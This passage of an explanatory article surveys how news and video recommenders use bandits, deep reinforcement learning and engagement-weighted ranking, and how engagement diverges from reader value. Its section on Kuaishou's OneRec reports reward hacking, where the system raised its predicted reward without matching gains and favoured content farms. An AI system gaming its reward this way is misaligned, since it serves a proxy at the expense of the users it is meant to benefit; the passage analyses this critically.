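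COFIBA had a higher CTR than CLUB on Yahoo's data, but a single bandit that served the same news to everyone did quite well. Li, Karatzoglou and Gentile attribute this to major stories that interest almost all readers. In a typical run, COFIBA put 83 per cent of the articles into one group, so for most news it needed only one way of dividing the audience. COFIBA's theory assumes that all articles are known in advance, which is never true of a news site, though the software can add new articles as they arrive.

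Wang, Wu and Wang (2016), in *Learning Hidden Features for Contextual Bandits*, borrow from matrix factorisation instead of clustering. Their method, HLinUCB, starts with known characteristics of an article, such as its topic and age, and adds a few hidden numbers that it learns from clicks. Some readers, for example, avoid news from unconfirmed sources. If the data doesn't describe a source's reliability, LinUCB keeps making the same error for those readers, while HLinUCB may learn a hidden number that captures some of the difference. Its score for an article has three parts:

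score = predicted CTR + bonus for uncertainty about the reader + bonus for uncertainty about the article's hidden numbers

After each visit, the algorithm updates its estimate of the reader's tastes using its estimate of the article's hidden numbers, then updates those numbers using its estimate of the reader's tastes. The second bonus makes the algorithm more likely to show articles whose hidden numbers are still poorly estimated.

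Wang, Wu and Wang replayed 45.8 million visits to Yahoo's front page from ten days in May 2009. The data had no reader identities, so they sorted visits into 160 groups and treated each group as one reader. HLinUCB clearly outperformed LinUCB, but it took about six days of data to overtake two bandits that used matrix factorisation without any article characteristics. (The later live trial of the news recommender DRN also included HLinUCB.)

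In the same study, conventional matrix factorisation without exploration did badly, even with two days of training and daily updates. The researchers blame the lack of exploration, which is probably part of the reason, but daily updates are also very slow for a page whose articles changed every hour. Google's collaborative filtering updated its counts with every click, so the test provides little evidence about that kind of system. Training in advance gave the bandits only a brief advantage, because new articles soon replaced those they had learned about.

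### Bandits at MSN and The New York Times

Microsoft began testing a contextual bandit on the MSN home page in September 2015. Editors still chose and ranked a few dozen articles, and the software, called the Decision Service, reordered them for each visitor. It used every visitor's location, plus age and previously clicked topics for those who had logged in. Agarwal and colleagues report that it used ε-greedy exploration, choosing at random an unusually high 33 per cent of the time, and deployed a new model every five minutes.

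In a two-week experiment, the bandit raised CTR by more than 25 per cent over the editors' own ranking in one section of the page, and by 5.3 per cent in another with ten times the traffic. The editors' ranking had beaten MSN's earlier attempts at machine learning. Agarwal and Langford, writing for Microsoft Research, give a 26 per cent rise in clicks on MSN as a whole. That figure seems to describe the smaller section, because the combined gain in the experiment would have been about 7 per cent if both sections started with similar CTRs.

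The developers also found that articles attracting quick clicks could gain an unfair lead. A click on a sensational headline may arrive within seconds, but it takes longer to establish whether a reader who hasn't clicked will do so later. The Decision Service therefore held all results for ten minutes before learning from them. This removes the advantage of a fast click, but a headline that attracts more clicks over the full ten minutes still has an advantage.

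Editors created another difficulty by pinning important stories in place. If the log records an editor's choice as the algorithm's own, estimates of how well the algorithm's choices work will be wrong. When Agarwal and colleagues simulated this error in 10 per cent of the training data, the system overestimated its performance by a factor of three. A newsroom that wants both a bandit and editorial control has to log editors' choices separately from the algorithm's.

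MSN made the service its default in early 2016. The news and entertainment site Complex also adopted it and reported a gain of more than 30 per cent over its editors' selection, with only about 35,000 recommendations a day. Microsoft opened a version to other companies as a public preview in May 2017. These accounts are about a decade old, so MSN may no longer use the service.

By 2019, The New York Times used bandits in several places, according to a published talk by one of its data scientists (Coenen, *Algorithmic Recommendations at The New York Times*). Until 2018, a recommendation box on its website could draw on anything from roughly the last seven days. The newspaper then switched to pools of articles that editors chose for particular parts of the home page. Bandits selected articles from these pools and retrained every 15 minutes.

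The newspaper's bandits used Thompson sampling to explore. For each article, the algorithm draws a random CTR from the range that is plausible given the data, then shows the article with the highest draw. In the earlier example, the established article's range is about 5 per cent plus or minus half a point, and the new one's is 3 per cent plus or minus 2.4 points. If both ranges follow a bell curve, the new article gets the higher draw about one time in five. As it gets more views, its range narrows, and it gets the higher draw less often unless its estimated CTR rises.

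Coenen reports that the bandits got more clicks than the editors' arrangement, partly because they kept showing older articles that people still wanted to read. One version estimated each article's appeal separately in seven regions of the United States and six elsewhere. It raised CTR slightly and recommended a somewhat wider range of articles, which was useful during the midterm elections, when many races were of local interest. Another version used the sections each person had read before.

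The New York Times used bandits alongside collaborative filtering, whereas CLUB and HLinUCB merge the two. According to a 2019 O'Reilly conference listing, the newspaper's models included popularity rankings, Thompson sampling, matrix factorisation and contextual bandits. In the interview *Using machine learning for content recommendations*, its data science director says her team had not solved the cold-start problem for collaborative filtering and might use another method, such as matching by content, where articles changed quickly. Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* reported in October 2024 that the home page, which has room for 50 to 60 stories at a time, still combined algorithms with editors' judgement.

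### Better estimates of the same reward

Exploration collects click data on articles whose appeal is uncertain. It gives new articles a chance to attract clicks, gives good articles another chance after an unlucky start, and shows when a once-popular article has lost its appeal. The downside is that some readers see articles the system predicts they will like less. This does little harm when editors have approved every article in the pool, as at Yahoo, MSN and The New York Times. On an open platform, random exploration could also show people spam or false reports.

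But exploration does not change the objective. A bandit rewarded for clicks will still settle on a vague headline if it draws more clicks than an informative one, and better exploration makes this happen sooner. The Yahoo tests, like Google's, could not reveal this problem because they measured success in clicks. MSN also measured visits per person and the length of visits, which held steady or improved. That is some evidence that the extra clicks did not drive readers away, at least over two weeks, but it doesn't show whether readers were better informed.

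The operator chooses to reward clicks, but a bandit can maximise any number it receives after showing an article. One advertising company used the Decision Service to maximise revenue. Exploration also makes it easier to test a different reward. A publisher that has logged reading time along with its random choices can estimate from the old data how a policy rewarded for reading time would have performed, without running a new experiment. Such a policy would still be myopic.

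## Planning for future clicks with deep reinforcement learning

A bandit counts only whether the reader clicks on the article it has just recommended. DRN, the best-known news recommender that looks further ahead, also counts the clicks it predicts at later requests. *DRN* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes the system's design and a month of live use in a commercial news app. Articles in this app aged quickly, receiving their last click 4.1 hours after publication on average.

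The researchers criticized earlier recommenders for optimizing only for the immediate click, ignoring how soon readers came back, and repeatedly showing similar articles. DRN has a component to address each problem.

### How DRN puts a value on an article

In RL, the state is the information the system has when it makes a choice, and the action is the choice itself. DRN's state includes 2,065 numbers about what the reader clicked on in the last hour, six hours, day, week and year, and 32 about the circumstances, such as the time and the weekday. The action is a candidate article, which DRN represents with features such as its publisher, its category, its recent click counts and how often its subject has come up in the reader's history.

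A neural network, called a deep Q-network, takes all these numbers and estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from showing article a in state s:

Q(s, a) = immediate reward + γ × future reward

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later reward counts. Nobody can observe the future reward when the reader clicks, so DRN builds a training target from the reader's next request:

target = r + γ × Q(s′, a*; W′), where a* is the article with the highest Q(s′, a; W)

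In this formula, r is the reward just received, s′ is the reader's new state, and W and W′ are two sets of network weights. DRN uses W to pick the best article for the new state and W′ to estimate that article's value. It then adjusts the network so that its original estimate moves towards the target.

The second set of weights corrects a tendency to overestimate future value. Suppose ten articles are all truly worth 0.10, but random errors make the network's estimates range from 0.07 to 0.13. If the network picks the article with the highest estimate and also uses that estimate as the future value, the result will be 0.13. Weights with different errors will probably value the same article closer to 0.10. This technique is called double Q-learning.

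DRN also splits Q into a value V(s), which depends only on the reader and the circumstances, and an advantage A(s, a), which depends on the article as well. V is the same for every candidate at a given request, so it doesn't affect their order. It does affect the training target, so an article's Q rises if articles of its kind tend to leave readers in a state with a high V, such as being in the mood to read more.

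### Rewarding return visits and testing altered copies

To take account of readers coming back, DRN gives each of them an activeness score between 0 and 1. It starts at 0.5, decays with time and rises by 0.32 whenever the reader returns and requests news:

activeness after t seconds = activeness at the last return × e^(−0.000012t)

Zheng and colleagues chose these numbers to suit someone who opens the app once a day. Over 24 hours, a score of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.18, and the next visit brings it back to 0.5. By the same formula, the score of someone who returns about every nine hours will eventually reach the maximum of 1.

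The combined reward is

reward = click + 0.05 × activeness

where a click counts as 1. One return visit therefore adds 0.05 × 0.32, or 0.016. This looks negligible next to a click, but the average article in the live test earned only about 0.01 clicks.

To explore, DRN copies its network and randomly changes the copy's weights by up to 10 per cent. Both networks rank the candidates, and DRN merges their rankings into one list for the reader. If the copy's articles get the better response, the original network moves a small step towards the copy; otherwise it stays the same. The copy keeps most of what the original has learned about the reader, so its suggestions are less likely to be completely unrelated to the reader's interests than the random suggestions ε-greedy makes.

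DRN chooses between the networks based on the reader's clicks on the merged list. This makes the comparison myopic, because a copy of the network can be chosen for attracting more clicks now even if it leads to fewer later.

### Why a thunderstorm alert loses to Kobe Bryant

To show why future reward matters, Zheng and colleagues imagine a reader called Mike, who is about equally likely to click on a thunderstorm alert and on a story about the basketball player Kobe Bryant. After reading the alert, he needs no more news about the storm, but after reading the Bryant story, he will probably want to read more about basketball. They conclude that the system should recommend the Bryant story. In the slides for their talk, they present the example as two rounds, with the two stories tied in the first.

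With some invented numbers, suppose each story has a 10 per cent chance of a click. If Mike sees the alert first, the best article at his next request is the Bryant story, still at 10 per cent. If he sees the Bryant story first, the best article next time is a follow-up with a 15 per cent chance. Looking one request ahead, with DRN's discount factor of 0.4, the totals are:

- alert: 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.14
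- Bryant: 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.16

The alert would need a click probability above 12 per cent to win, whereas a myopic system would show it at anything above 10.

The alert ranks lower because it tells Mike what he needs to know and so leads to no more clicks, whereas his interest in basketball leads to more. The same calculation would count against a notice about polling hours or a product recall. It could also favour ongoing coverage that leaves the main question open over a single article that answers it.

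The example is hypothetical, and the researchers don't report that DRN pushed real warnings down the list. Counting future reward can also help readers. Mike may be glad to read more about basketball. And an article that disappoints people and makes them close the app reduces future reward, so counting that loss can steer DRN away from some clickbait that a bandit would show.

The more basic fault is that the reward ignores how much a storm warning matters to Mike. An objective that counts only immediate clicks has the same fault, but it would at least rank the two stories equally. Counting future clicks as well puts the alert below the other story. A publisher could correct this by adding a score for importance, as Aftenposten does with its journalists' ratings of news value, or by having editors place urgent warnings themselves.

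The same reasoning appears in work on short videos. Zhang, Yao and Xiao (2023), in *On Modeling Long-Term User Engagement from Stochastic Feedback*, give the example of news videos that attract more clicks than bloopers from a drama series, although the bloopers lead people to watch more videos about the series and its cast. They conclude that ranking by predicted clicks alone can be a mistake. That can be true for a platform that wants more viewing, but the number of videos watched can't show whether viewers are better off with the bloopers.

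### How far ahead DRN looks

With a discount factor of 0.4, a click at the next request counts 0.4 times as much as a click now. A click two requests ahead counts 0.16 times as much, and a click ten requests ahead about 0.0001 times as much. If every request brought the same reward, the current one would make up 60 per cent of the total, the next 24 per cent and the one after that about 10 per cent.

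The app's readers typically made several requests within about half an hour and then left for some hours, so most of what DRN plans for probably happens within one sitting. The activeness score extends that period a little by rewarding DRN when readers return within a day or so. DRN therefore has little reason to plan for changes in a reader's tastes over months, so it is only a limited example of the manipulation that some researchers fear from RL.

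A discount factor can also represent the probability that the reader stays for the next recommendation. A factor of 0.4 then means a 60 per cent chance of leaving after each request. Zhang, Yao and Xiao replace the fixed factor with a prediction, learned from past sessions, of how likely a viewer is to leave after a particular video. This is more realistic, but it makes the problem with the thunderstorm alert worse. A person who closes the app after finding what they came for looks the same as one who leaves in annoyance, and the future reward is zero in both cases.

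One of the main drawbacks of Q-learning is that a deep Q-network normally needs a record of every available candidate, often several hundred for each recommendation, to find the best next action. Zhang, Yao and Xiao avoid this by estimating how many clicks followed each video under the recommender already in use and adding that estimate to the video's ranking score. In a one-week live test with at least 630,000 people in each group, their method raised the number of videos viewed per person by 2.7 per cent and viewing time by 1.6 per cent. A simpler version that did not account for the randomness of clicks and departures produced no significant gain.

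### What the month-long test found

Zheng and colleagues tested several versions of DRN in the news app, adding one component at a time. They used intra-list similarity (ILS) to measure the diversity of the articles that readers clicked on. ILS is the average similarity between the articles in a list, here based on the words they contain, so a lower ILS means more diversity.

| Version | CTR | CTR in the top five places | ILS of clicked articles |
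|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward only | 0.0100 | 0.0135 | 0.1546 |
| With future reward | 0.0111 | 0.0139 | 0.1935 |
| With future reward and activeness | 0.0089 | 0.0110 | 0.1713 |
| The same, with ε-greedy exploration | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.1907 |
| Full system, exploring with altered copies | 0.0113 | 0.0149 | 0.1216 |

Adding future reward raised CTR by 11 per cent, or about one extra click for every 900 articles shown. In the top five places the gain was only 3 per cent. The articles people clicked on also became 25 per cent more similar to one another. The Bryant example would lead us to expect this, since a system that values follow-up clicks should favour subjects that people keep reading about. Zheng and colleagues had criticised earlier recommenders for showing articles that were too similar, and planning ahead made that problem worse on this measure.

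Adding activeness reversed about half of the rise in similarity, but it cut CTR by a fifth, to below its starting level. A publisher might accept fewer clicks if readers returned more often. Zheng and colleagues write that the component improves activeness and promise to demonstrate this, but they report results for clicks, ranking accuracy and diversity, not return visits.

The full system had the highest CTR and the lowest ILS, so Holzleitner and colleagues, in their review of field tests in news, describe DRN as increasing both clicks and diversity. That is true of the whole system, but adding future reward reduced diversity, and the improvement came with the altered copies. The experiment also didn't test the altered copies on a network without future reward. Because the copies compete for immediate clicks, a myopic recommender with the same exploration might have done just as well, so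 the experiment can't show that the full system needed to plan ahead.

The differences may also be less certain than they appear when reported to four decimal places. The test divided about 64,600 readers evenly among ten methods, five of them rivals to DRN, or roughly 6,500 readers each. Use of the app was very uneven, so a few heavy readers could have affected a group's average. The tables include no margins of error.

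The researchers tried different combinations of settings for DRN and kept the one with the best click-through rate. These settings included the discount factor and the weight of 0.05 on activeness, which together determine how much anything beyond the current click affects DRN's recommendations. If the researchers had instead looked for the best rate of users returning, they might have chosen quite different values.

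### From Q-learning to models that generate recommendations

DRN has had few successors in news. Veselý (2023), in *A Comparative Performance Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning News Recommender Systems*, calls RL studies of news "exceedingly rare" and notes that most use private data. He tested several deep RL methods on Microsoft's public news dataset and found them workable but not ground-breaking. *Improving News Recommendations through Hybrid Sentiment Modelling and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents DRN as the notable example of RL. Other news systems described as RL actually use bandit algorithms. *Enhancing Prediction Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, combines them with conventional ranking models.

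The largest recent deployments serve video. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company whose apps have 400 million daily users, runs OneRec, which its developers describe in the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). OneRec is a generative recommender, in which a single model produces the recommendation without separate stages for finding and ranking candidates. It represents each video by a sequence of three codes, from general to specific, and generates them one after another, much as a language model generates words.

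OneRec first learns to reproduce what people watched under the old recommender. RL then pushes it towards videos with higher rewards. For a sample of users, the model generates up to several hundred candidates, and a second neural network, the reward model, gives each one a score based on predicted clicks, likes, comments and viewing. OneRec compares every candidate with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

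If four candidates score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes the last video more likely and the first less likely, but limits how much the model can change in one step.

Unlike DRN's target, this calculation includes no next state. Each video's reward depends only on the predicted response to that video, so in this respect OneRec is closer to a contextual bandit than to a planner. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that the newer version links short-term viewing to long-term returns by fixed rules, and gives direct optimisation of long-term value by the model as a future aim. The thunderstorm argument therefore applies to OneRec only to the extent that its reward model has learned to favour such videos for other reasons.

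### Reward hacking at Kuaishou

Reward hacking is when a system raises its reward without delivering what the reward stands for. OneRec's developers report "slight reward hacking" in an experiment that rewarded the model for the predicted probability that a user would view the video. Letting the model learn from its own latest suggestions, rather than from those of an earlier version, raised this predicted reward by more than 5 per cent, but time spent in the app only went from 1.51 to 1.56 per cent above the old recommender. The developers blame the way they defined the reward. Some of the gap may reflect how hard it is to increase total time in the app, since it did rise a little.

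In the same experiments, people viewed fewer videos than with the old recommender, by 13 to 15 per cent in most settings. RL does not account for all of this fall. With 128 candidates per request, views had already fallen by 12.8 per cent before RL was added, and RL took the fall to 15.1 per cent. With 512 candidates, RL made the fall slightly smaller. When the developers switched to the broader reward based on several kinds of engagement, RL increased both time in the app and the number of videos viewed by a few tenths of a per cent.

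RL also damaged the model's ability to generate valid codes, a problem that would not have shown up in any engagement score. After training, more than half of the code sequences it generated matched no existing video. Lowering the probability of poor candidates had probably also made valid codes about as unlikely as invalid ones. The developers added a reward for valid sequences. When they applied it only to the model's five most probable candidates, the model produced valid codes for those but became less reliable on the rest. Applying the reward to randomly chosen candidates raised the overall rate of valid codes to 95 per cent.

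Without extra filtering, OneRec also showed many more videos from content farms, which mostly recycle and re-edit other people's material. The reward model scored videos on predicted engagement, and these evidently did well. Kuaishou then reduced their reward whenever their share of recommendations passed a set limit. This cut their exposure by 9.6 per cent with no loss of viewing time, which suggests that viewers did not much miss them.

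OneRec-V2 replaced the reward model's predictions with a reward based on actual viewing time. It compares how long someone watched a video with how long the same person watched others of similar length. Videos in the top quarter earn a reward of 1, those the person marks "dislike" earn −1, and the rest earn 0. The developers argue that using real feedback avoids reward hacking. It does prevent the model from exploiting errors in a predicted score, but viewing time is still a proxy, and a video can hold people's attention without being worth their time.

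The choice of reward affects what people do. In a comparison on Kuaishou's main app, RL with the reward model raised comments by 15.5 per cent and time in the app by 0.27 per cent over the first OneRec, while RL based on viewing time raised comments by 0.9 per cent and time in the app by 0.30 per cent. Both versions used the same new architecture, so most of the difference probably comes from the reward and the data that went with it.

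### Keeping the training stable and looking past the click

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), researchers from Kuaishou and a Chinese university, have since studied why RL training of this kind often breaks down, in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*. They used records of Amazon purchases and scored the candidates with a fixed model. In all three product categories, the accuracy of one of the architectures they tested dropped sharply under each of two common RL methods and did not recover.

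Unwanted items caused the trouble. Standard methods can keep lowering the probability of an item that is already very unlikely, and a few such items can dominate training. The researchers' method makes the reduction smaller as the item's probability approaches zero. It was more stable than the competing methods, but not always more accurate. With the same architecture, one competing method scored better on all three categories before it collapsed. All the methods also kept some ordinary training on what people chose, partly to discourage reward hacking.

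Other companies have tried to improve the reward by including what happens after the click. *HGenPush* (2026), a paper on push notifications for videos, reports that training on clicks alone led to clickbait. To fix this, it uses RL to reward notifications based on which videos people watch in the session that follows, with deductions for videos they dislike. This is a better test of a notification than the click, but like DRN's future reward, it gives no credit to a notification that tells someone all they need to know.

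Pinterest's system credits a recommendation with later saves and downloads without using RL. Pinterest also added a penalty for images that people open and close within a second. Wang and colleagues report that this improved the overall figures on the home feed, but a longer measurement showed less engagement and poorer retention among people who were not core users. After Pinterest shortened the limit to half a second for these less active users, the penalty worked for both groups. DRN's results are averages over all readers, so they could hide a similar difference between groups.

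The nearest equivalent in audio is Spotify's podcast recommender, which forecasts listening over 60 days. None of these systems was built for news, and one of Kuaishou's results suggests that the methods may not transfer easily. In a test where OneRec-V2 handled every request, likes on the main app rose by 15 per cent and comments by 29 per cent compared with the first version. Views of new videos with little history fell by 45 per cent, and cluster density rose by 12 per cent, which probably means that recommendations were more alike. The comparison covers the whole system, so RL may not have caused these changes. A similar fall in views of new items would probably do more harm at a newspaper, where almost everything worth recommending is new, than on a video platform, which can rely on its back catalogue for some time.

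## Why the most engaging articles are often not the ones readers value

Suppose a news app shows two articles 1,000 times each. Article A is a plain account of a new rent law. It gets 40 clicks, and 32 of those readers are glad they opened it. Article B has the headline "Actor Finally Explains His Disappearance." It gets 100 clicks, but the actor explains very little, and only 20 readers are glad they opened it. A recommender that ranks by clicks puts B first, even though, per 1,000 showings, B leaves 12 fewer readers glad than A does and 72 more who regret the click or are indifferent.

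The loss grows as the recommender learns. If the app splits 2,000 showings evenly between the two articles, it gets 140 clicks and 52 glad readers. Once it learns that B attracts more clicks, it gives B all 2,000 showings and gets 200 clicks and 40 glad readers. Clicks rise by 43 per cent and glad readers fall by 23 per cent, but the app logs only the clicks.

### Goodhart's law in a ranking

Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in the 1970s. The law, as usually stated, is that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. This can happen in a ranking even if nobody cheats, because choosing the articles with the highest scores also favors those whose scores most overstate their value to readers.

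Suppose an article's power to attract clicks is the sum of two unrelated parts, its worth to readers and the appeal of its headline and photograph, and that both follow a bell curve with the same spread. If a recommender picks the most clickable of 10 articles, its choice will on average be 1.1 standard deviations above the typical article on each part. (A standard deviation measures how far values usually lie from their average.) With 1,000 articles to choose from, both figures rise to 2.3. Readers get a better article from the larger pool, but its power to attract clicks now overstates its worth by about twice as much.

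Readers can also end up worse off, because the articles with the strongest packaging may have the weakest content. A vague headline, for instance, often works best for an article with little to report. If packaging varies twice as much as worth and their correlation is −0.6, the most clickable of 10 articles is on average worth 0.2 standard deviations less than the typical article, and the most clickable of 1,000 is worth 0.4 less.

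These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the pool of candidates may matter so much. X ranks posts from almost anyone, while Aftenposten's editors approve every article before the software ranks it, which should remove the worst mismatches between headline and content.

### The weighted score that ranks a feed

Large social platforms usually rank posts by a weighted sum of predicted actions, as X does:

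score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Each P is a predicted probability and each w is a weight. Facebook's 2018 formula was of the same kind. X at first withheld its weights, and a computer scientist quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* called the January 2026 release "redacted". Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article for a Russian technology site, that X added its working weights on 13 August.

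*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, counts about sixty predictions for each post. The table applies four of the weights to two invented posts about a court ruling, one that explains the ruling and one that insults the judges.

| Action | Weight | Probability, explanation | Probability, insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
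| Report the post | −234 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| **Total score** | | **0.078** | **0.112** |

The insult ranks first because the user is more likely to reply to it, although they are more than three times as likely to like the explanation as the insult. The formula gives a grateful reply the same weight as a furious one. The penalty for reports lowers the insult's score slightly. If the predicted chance of the user reporting the insult rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 4,000, the explanation would rank above it.

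Some users divided the weight of a report, 234, by the weight of a like, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, this is wrong because the weights multiply predictions about one viewer, not counts of what other people have already done. Reports are so rare that they need a very large weight to affect the score at all. Replies are also rarer than likes, which partly explains why a reply has ten times the weight of a like.

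X then multiplies the total score of each post from an account the user doesn't follow by 0.75, spreads out posts that are too similar, and gives a few posts from little-known authors a chance to appear. These steps make the feed more varied, but none of them measures whether people were glad to have seen a post.

### When people use a platform more and benefit less

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives a mathematical account of how people can engage heavily with things they don't value. It compares a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. A host who judges only by the empty bowl will refill it in either case.

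The model treats each user as two decision-makers. The reflective side thinks ahead, and the researchers take its preferences to be what the person really wants. The impulsive side reacts only to the item in front of it. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective side while its interest lasts.
- W is the value of whatever else the person could have done in that time.
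- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item triggers the impulse to see another. The researchers call this moreishness.

A session begins with a phase in which the reflective side is interested. This lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each one brings a net benefit of v − W. After that, the person would rather stop but leaves only when an item fails to trigger the impulse. This second phase adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each at a cost of W. The totals are:

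expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective side keeps the person away from the platform altogether, and both totals are zero.

If W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.8, the average session with no impulse lasts five items and brings a benefit of 2.5. A platform might then change its content and see the average session lengthen to six items. The benefit rises to 3 if the new content holds people's real interest for longer (q of about 0.83), but falls to 1.5 if the content is only more moreish (p = 0.5). The platform cannot tell from session length which change occurred, because the average is six items in both cases.

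Moreish content is not always bad, because people often enjoy what grips them. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore consider content whose value rises with its moreishness. The next table uses their formulas with the invented values W = 1, q = 0.8 and v = 1.2 + 0.8p.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 1.0 |
| 0.80 | 9 | 0.2 |
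| 0.82 | 0 | 0 |

Up to a moreishness of 0.5, a platform that pursues longer sessions also helps its users. Beyond that point, sessions keep getting longer while the benefit shrinks, until users suddenly quit. A company watching session length would see steady improvement until then. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in this example the content that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero benefit.

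Engagement can rise while the reader's benefit falls, even without impulse. If p stays at zero while q rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and v falls from 1.5 to 1.2, the average session doubles from five items to ten, but the benefit drops from 2.5 to 2. Thin coverage of a long-running story might have this effect.

The platform in the model is designed to benefit its users, not to make a profit, but it mistakenly assumes that what people do shows what they want. A public broadcaster that ranked articles in its news app by time spent could therefore go wrong in the same way as a company that sells advertising.

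The model makes strong assumptions: items are interchangeable, content doesn't adapt during a session, and people know accurately whether a visit will be worth it. People who overestimate the benefit would keep coming back even when visits aren't worth it, so the model may predict that people leave sooner than they do. It also doesn't show how much of the content on any real platform lies beyond the turning point.

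### What Twitter users thought of the tweets chosen for them

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed Twitter users about their feeds. In February 2023, they recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. Participants installed a browser extension that hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets the engagement-based ranking chose for them. At the same time, the researchers downloaded the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed.

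Participants then rated the tweets from both feeds in random order. For each tweet, they reported which emotions its author expressed, which emotions they felt themselves and whether they wanted to see similar tweets. If a tweet was political, they also rated its leaning, its hostility to the other side and how it made them feel about each side. Because both feeds belonged to the same person at the same time, the comparison accounts for the possibility that people choose to follow angry accounts.

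The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations. A positive number means the measure was higher in the engagement-based feed.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | |
| Partisanship | | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side | | +0.24 |
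| Reader's feeling towards the other side | | −0.17 |
| Reader's feeling towards their own side | | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Ranking by engagement had substantial effects on anger, while its other effects were mostly small. In the engagement-based feed, 62 per cent of political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feed. Readers reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety with the engagement-based feed. The researchers had predicted that it would leave readers happier and less angry, on the theory that a company keeps whatever brings people back.

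The last row is the most relevant to the gap between engagement and value. People slightly preferred the engagement-based selection overall, but they preferred the chronological list for political tweets. Twitter's internal experiments had also found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based feed. The ranking was therefore better at holding attention than at finding tweets people wanted, most clearly in politics. The overall failure was much milder than in the example of articles A and B, where the more popular choice left fewer people glad.

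Twitter released part of its code about a month after the study. According to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, the accompanying notes listed a reply at 27 times the weight of a retweet, and a like at half the weight of a retweet. A reply thus counted 54 times as much as a like, a much wider gap than in X's 2026 weights. This gap could help explain the anger, since angry tweets may provoke more replies, but the study didn't test individual weights.

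The study covers only one moment on one platform, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Rating twenty tweets one by one is also unlike scrolling past them. The chronological feed is an imperfect baseline because the ranking had probably influenced whom people followed. However, the researchers also had GPT-4 judge the tweets' emotions and politics, and the results agreed with the readers' ratings.

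### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also used the ratings to simulate a different feed. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The ten highest-scoring tweets became the new feed, with ties broken at random.

This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than the engagement-based feed, and it was less partisan and less hostile. But the fall in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement-based feed. The two feeds did not differ significantly in their effect on how readers felt about either side.

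Ranking by engagement showed people more tweets from their political opponents. These made up 16 per cent of the political tweets in the engagement-based feed, compared with 11 per cent in the chronological feed, while the share from the reader's own side barely changed. Readers who want to know what their opponents are saying might get a better idea from the engagement-based feed, although many of the tweets would be hostile.

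Milli and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study of Facebook, where ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. They suggest that preferring one's own political side may be a considered choice as well as a reflex. The small pool of tweets may also have mattered. Half were included because Twitter expected users to engage with them, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to choose from.

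Stated preference had only three possible scores, so many tweets tied, and the rule for breaking ties can change a feed considerably. When the researchers put the less hostile tweet first instead of choosing at random, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

### News organisations lose ground to agitators

Most tweets are not news articles, but Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) also used the same data, in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, to find out which accounts gained and lost viewers. They matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones, then counted how many of the 376 would have seen each account in each feed.

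The Associated Press appeared in 52 people's chronological feeds but in only 12 of the engagement-based ones. The New York Times fell from 56 to 23, and BBC World from 37 to 7. Reuters, NPR, CNN and the Washington Post also appeared in far fewer engagement-based feeds. Most of the accounts that gained exposure belonged to provocateurs and influencers. After allowing for other differences, accounts whose tweets stirred up more conflict gained exposure, and accounts that often linked to other websites lost it. The loss for accounts that link matters to news publishers, who usually tweet to send people to an article.

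Some of these losses have causes other than a preference for anger. News agencies post all day, which helps them in a chronological list. Efstratiou and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of a gain was a reply or retweet from Elon Musk, who owned the company. Musk's own reach rose from 94 people to 179. Right-leaning accounts gained more than others, but that advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for Musk's attention, the accounts' verification status and the style of their tweets. The analysis is correlational, so it cannot establish that the ranking rewarded conflict itself.

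### Lower-quality news attracts more engagement per post

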